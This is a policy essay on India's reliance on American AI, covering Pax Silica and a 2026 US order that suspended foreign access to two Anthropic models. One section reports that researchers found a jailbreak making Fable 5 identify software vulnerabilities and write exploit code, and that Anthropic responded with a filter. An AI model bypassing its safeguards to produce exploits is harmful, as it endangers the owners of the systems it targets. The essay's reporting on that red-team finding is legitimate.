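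The American supplier can cut off service as well as raise its prices. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut off the refiner Nayara in July 2025. Amit Shukla, who works on cyber diplomacy in India's foreign ministry, told a conference that Indian AI companies rent foreign services whose owners could stop them without notice: "anybody can feel very upset about you and switch it off" (ThePrint (2026)). The economists García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition*, argue that losing a rented model is more dangerous than losing access to chips, because the model is gone at once, while export controls on chips take months to hurt and so give supply chains time to adjust.

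These cases undermine Saran's test for trusted vendors. Microsoft is based in a country under the rule of law, yet it cut off an Indian customer. An open-weight model from Alibaba fails the test, but Beijing could not switch off a downloaded copy. The vendor's home country still matters, because Chinese models may carry censorship or hidden weaknesses, but a buyer should check other things too. *India Must Build AI Choice, Not AI Dependence*, published by India's World, recommends that India become "source-agnostic", which would suit AI models better than telephone networks.

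The premise is true, and it is more useful when India applies it to each layer of technology separately. Chinese network equipment near a disputed border poses a different risk from a Chinese model running on an Indian company's own server.

### How much bargaining weight does India have?

Saran rests India's weight on its size, its skilled workers and its expected growth. In the 2023 interview he predicted a $10 trillion economy in less than a decade. (He put the current figure at two and a half trillion dollars and, a few minutes later, at close to three and a half, which was about right.)

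A large market gives a government leverage only if it can credibly threaten to close that market, and India would hurt its own companies and users if it shut out American services. India's engineers are valuable, but many of them already work for American firms. India also lacks a product that others cannot do without. Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026) notes that India has neither AI companies like OpenAI nor China's rare earths.

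The more serious problem is that Washington may have had a different reason for giving India technology. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ashley Tellis writes that successive American governments did so in the hope that India would become a great power able to balance China. If so, India's influence depends on how much the United States wants a counterweight. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, an essay in India's World, argues that India loses from both rivalry and reconciliation between Washington and Beijing unless it fully joins one technology bloc. A thaw would harm India, the essay argues, because the Americans would have less reason to court China's neighbours.

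That is too bleak. Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that Indian officials said in June 2026 they had obtained an American pledge of continued access to AI. A country with no influence would have struggled to get even that pledge.

American companies are also building data centres in India on a huge scale. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, from October 2026, concludes that the boom makes India central to the American strategy for exporting AI, "despite its non-aligned mantra". But India attracted the investment with a 20-year tax holiday and cheaper land and power, and much of the computing capacity open to its own users sits idle, even at subsidised prices. Rhodium's finding is awkward for officials who talk of autonomy, since India is subsidising investment that deepens its dependence on American firms. Each side can hurt the other,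 because the companies cannot easily move the data centres and the buildings would be worth little without American chips, but India would suffer sooner.

India can therefore bargain for exceptions and assurances. It has not yet shown that it can bargain for control.

### Can a partner refuse to obey?

Saran told Muñiz that India could build up its defences against China and still do business there, which he called finding "peace in grey". His best argument is that China has done the same: it has been hostile to Japan and has threatened American bases in the Pacific, while trading with both countries on an enormous scale.

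Technology choices may be harder to reverse than trade choices. An importer can change its supplier of steel within months, but The Week's *Autonomy 2.0* (2026) describes decisions on mobile standards, chip supply, cloud systems and AI as "generational commitments". Engineers learn one system and companies write software for it, and soon it is harder to leave than to obey. Washington has also become less patient. *Can’t have both* (2026), from Business Today, reports that the US government drafted a letter asking countries to choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, after Kazakhstan decided to join both the American-led Pax Silica and a rival Chinese initiative.

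In his 2019 interview, Saran complained that the United States had refused to exempt India from its sanctions on Iranian oil, and that Tehran would now see India as unreliable. A reader who commented on ThePrint's version pointed out that this was contradictory, because a truly autonomous country would not need an exemption. India stopped buying Iranian oil, but it kept buying Russian oil after 2022, and the United States imposed the extra tariff in 2025 in response.

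India has nonetheless avoided committing exclusively to either country. In *India and a Changing Global Order* (2026), Vaishnav, Lalwani and colleagues find that Trump's second term has unsettled India's surroundings but has not overturned its strategy of hedging and diversifying. In September 2026 Modi hosted Xi Jinping at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where Xi promoted open-source AI (Hindustan Times, *Xi's open-source AI pitch*, 2026). Two months later India signed another American-led declaration on AI supply chains (Outlook India, *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

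India can refuse to choose between the two, but doing so hurts it most where it has no other supplier. Saran's premise holds much better in diplomacy than in advanced chips. His argument would be stronger if he said how much alternative capacity India should pay for, and in which layers of technology. His "third way" with Brussels is about regulation and does not provide the technology needed to run a data centre.

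### What smaller countries can use

Saran did not design this advice for smaller states. In the 2019 interview he described minor powers as those "compelled to choose between competing regimes", and wanted India to aim higher. In 2022 he said to let neighbours embrace China if they wished, since many had already learned the harmful consequences. India can follow that advice more easily than a small country that cannot withstand those consequences.

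Some smaller states have one scarce resource to offer. Kazakhstan has critical minerals, which is probably why both camps wanted it, and the United Arab Emirates has money. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, describes an agreement under which Emirati capital will fund a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. The data must stay in India, under Indian rules. Joshi considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries but does not think they must therefore depend on the United States or China. The deal gives India more control over its data, but India will still rely on American chips.

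India now offers poorer countries low-cost AI models along with its digital public infrastructure. Gateway House, a think tank in Mumbai, reports that India has made the offer to more than 45 countries, telling them they need not choose between "digital colonisation" and isolation. This is close to Saran's idea of India as a development superpower, and for payments it is a real alternative. A country that accepts still needs chips and a cloud provider, and it also comes to depend on India unless its own engineers can run the systems.

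In an article for ThePrint, García-Herrero and Dutta argue that only a couple of states can afford a frontier laboratory. They propose a coalition of economies that together hold enough of the technology stack to form a third option, and they want India to help lead it. No member would own every layer, so small countries could contribute whatever they do well. Saran's preference for choosing partners issue by issue gives India little reason to bind itself to such a coalition. Shah (2026), in *India's middle-power dilemma*, expects any Indian move towards a coalition of middle powers to be slow at best.

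The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) offers the advice that other countries can most easily apply. It recommends that a middle power use whichever model fits the task, whether American, open-source or home-built, and focus on spreading its use in farming, health and education. One example is a small language model that lets farmers ask questions aloud in their own language. The main obstacle there is a shortage of local data, which a small country can start collecting without anyone's permission.

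## Pax Silica and the 2026 cut-off of American AI models

India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping for secure supply chains in AI, chips and critical minerals, on 20 February 2026. Less than four months later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Indians, from two of the most capable American AI models. Saran had recommended a close technology partnership with Washington, so both events test his advice.

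### What India joined

Saran does not seem to have commented publicly on Pax Silica. Asia Media Centre's account of his New Zealand talks, published five days after the launch, does not mention the grouping. But Pax Silica resembles what he asked for in 2023, when he wanted the two countries to favour trusted vendors, write standards together and perhaps pool funds for large investments.

The United States launched the Pax Silica grouping in Washington on 12 December 2025. Renewable Matter's *India embraces AI, joins US Pax Silica* (2026) credits Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, with organising it. Members sign a declaration of shared aims. International Intrigue's *Behold… Pax Silica!* quotes the State Department's summary of these aims: a secure silicon supply chain, fewer "coercive dependencies" (mostly on China), and new technology for "aligned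 nations".

In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) counts seven mentions of artificial intelligence in the declaration and one of semiconductors, though Indian media first described Pax Silica as a chip club. Its scope runs from energy and minerals to frontier models, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026). The most useful part for India is a promise to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Washington had planned to ration India's chips under the diffusion rule of January 2025, but Pax Silica had no licensing requirements when India signed.

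India did not take part in the December launch, most likely because of its trade dispute with Washington. ISAS's *India and the United States Pax Silica and the AI Partnership* describes a year of friction over tariffs and Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* notes that one of the institution's analysts had predicted India would join once it had a trade deal. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that Washington would invite India. After the two governments reached an interim trade deal, India signed on the last day of the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi.

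### Does joining commit India to the American side?

Desai (2026), in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, describes India's accession to Pax Silica as a shift from "cautious equidistance to selective technological alignment". "Alignment" is right, but India had stopped being equidistant years earlier, when it banned TikTok and moved away from Huawei.

Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei. The trade deal may restrict India more than the declaration does. The deal commits both sides to set rules of origin, which specify how much of a product must be made in India for it to count as Indian. Such rules can make it harder to assemble Chinese parts in India and sell the result to Americans.

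Washington could still make membership more exclusive, and has drafted a letter asking countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, questioned this approach on 17 August in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026). He calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", but doubts that the United States should tie it to a choice between the two powers. Many governments already worry about depending on Washington, and he asks whether they want to bet on Trump's policies when these "might not have staying power". He also doubts that AI is a zero-sum contest, since countries will have to manage its risks together.

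Washington's reversals on the diffusion rule and on Nvidia's H20 chip support Bremmer's point about staying power. A country that gave up Chinese suppliers to please one administration could find that the next administration, or even the same one, no longer cared which suppliers it used.

Until June, then, India had a closer partnership with the United States and freedom to deal with others, roughly as Saran had recommended. The partnership's value was less clear. In February the Takshashila Institution called Pax Silica's fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy".

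### The order of 12 June

Saran reportedly responded to the June order by saying that such restrictions now reach people as well as chips.

The order concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that the American company Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

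Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

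The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. India Gazette's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and hoped to lift the controls quickly.

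Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the specific ability that alarmed Washington was already available from a Chinese supplier.

Saran's reaction is broadly correct. The German broadcaster DW notes that earlier American controls had mainly covered chips and hardware. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. But American controls had applied to people before. The October 2022 rules covered US citizens as well as chips, and under the older idea of a "deemed export", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts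 as sending it abroad.

The order was new in sorting the customers of an ordinary online service by citizenship. It barred an Indian engineer in California from using Fable 5, but would have let an American visiting Delhi use it if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart. This is awkward for Saran's 2023 plan, which relied on skilled Indians moving easily into American technology companies. That year he also supported limits on some technology exports, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers is an obvious candidate. But the order treated allies and adversaries alike, so being a trusted partner did not help.

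### The effect in India, and how access returned

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Anthropic's revenue there had doubled since October 2025. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

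The cut-off did less practical damage than the alarm over it suggested. García-Herrero and Dutta write that many people lost tools they "had built their work around", but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The company also did not retreat from India. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that in August it appointed its third senior Indian executive in seven months.

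Losing Mythos 5 was more serious for the few who had it. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had called the challenge from its predecessor, Mythos Preview, "unprecedented", and that India had spent weeks seeking access. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *ET Morning Brief* that India had only just gained access through Glasswing when the order came.

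Americans got their access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it was still discussing access for foreign members of Glasswing with the government.

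Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give US agencies early access to powerful new models for testing before release, and to warn them promptly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments do not include notifying India or any other foreign government of a future cut-off.

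India used its membership of Pax Silica to complain about the cut-off. S. Krishnan, the senior official in its IT ministry, raised it at the grouping's second summit, in Washington in late June. He told Seth that American officials had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Helberg was more guarded in Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026), describing "very sensitive national security discussions" and a "gradual, measured approach".

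The assurance is therefore weaker than it sounds. It comes from India's account of a conversation and covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could withhold the next model without breaking the assurance. In March, Bhandari had urged the State Department to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw American technology from countries that adopted it, but India got a version of that promise only after a withdrawal.

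### Four ways to depend less on Washington's decisions

Indian business leaders and foreign-policy analysts responded with three main proposals: a national fund, open-weight models and a coalition of middle powers. In May, ORF had already published a fourth proposal for a negotiated "corridor" for access to American models.

| Proposal | Cost | What India would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| National fund for sovereign AI | About $5 billion a year, plus a $21 billion credit guarantee | Imported chips |
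| Open-weight models, including Chinese ones | Low: mainly computing power and engineers | Imported chips, and foreign developers for new versions |
| Coalition of middle powers | Shared among members, after long negotiations | Its partners, and American chip technology |
| Trusted corridor with the United States | Mostly diplomacy and security checks | Washington's decisions |

Mohandas Pai, a technology investor and former chief financial officer of Infosys, proposed the fund. Each year, India would spend nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. It would still import every advanced processor, and $5 billion would not be enough to compete at the frontier. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, says in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI* that it takes more than $100 billion "to even get in the game". Pai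 himself calls frontier language models a massive bubble, according to ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026).

A fund makes more sense for data centres and smaller models. Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, had already released two open models at the February summit, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that after the order, the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. By December India had unveiled a series of models under the IndiaAI Mission. Lan (2026) calls the series "Chariot-1" in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?*, a commentary in China's state-run *Global Times*.

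Saran wants India to produce technology, but a state-run frontier laboratory would not suit his views. In New Zealand he praised a model in which the state builds shared infrastructure and private firms build services on top of it. He also said that India's global role was to solve everyday problems rather than dominate scientific development. His position is close to that of Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, which had just agreed to build products on Anthropic's models. Both men argue in Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models* that applications will create more value than a race to build the largest models.

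Vembu prefers smaller open-weight models, both Indian and Chinese, and asks, "why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" Using them is the cheapest way to keep a service running when an American supplier is no longer available. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Indian companies were already considering China's GLM-5.2 and Qwen in July, and warns that Washington might read widespread adoption as a political signal. Such models are a weaker substitute for Mythos, because India has few proven alternatives of its own in advanced cybersecurity. Beijing might also restrict what Chinese companies release. India's World reports that China is considering a ban on exports of its best technology.

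Indian, American or European open-weight models would pass Saran's 2023 test for trusted vendors, and Chinese ones would not. But Anthropic passes it too.

In García-Herrero and Dutta's coalition, Taiwan and South Korea would supply computing power, the Gulf energy, Europe research and regulation, and India data and engineers. The two authors write that the members would together have a larger economy than the United States. India and France took a small step in this direction in June by agreeing to set up a working group on AI governance. Kapoor (2026) reports in *National Security vs AI Access* that President Macron was talking about closer AI cooperation with India within two days of the order.

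The coalition would be weakest in chips. Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to Taiwanese and South Korean factories, as it did to TSMC over Huawei. Saran's "third way" with Brussels is close to this proposal, and in 2022 he wanted France and the European Union as partners. But he also wanted the United States in that partnership, while the coalition is meant to manage without it.

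The corridor fits his stated views best. Chaudhuri (2026) proposed it in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, published on ORF's site less than four weeks before the order. India would negotiate access to frontier models in return for meeting agreed security conditions. ORF's American affiliate, ORF America, has also published a plan for cooperation on AI jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. ORF America's *Why Technology Alliances Matter* calls the plan a credible roadmap. Yet Dhruva Jaishankar (the foreign minister's son) and Bean concede in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, also written for ORF America, that the order raised concerns about American reliability. A corridor would have protected India in June only if it had bound the US Commerce Department, and the assurance that Krishnan described does not bind the department.
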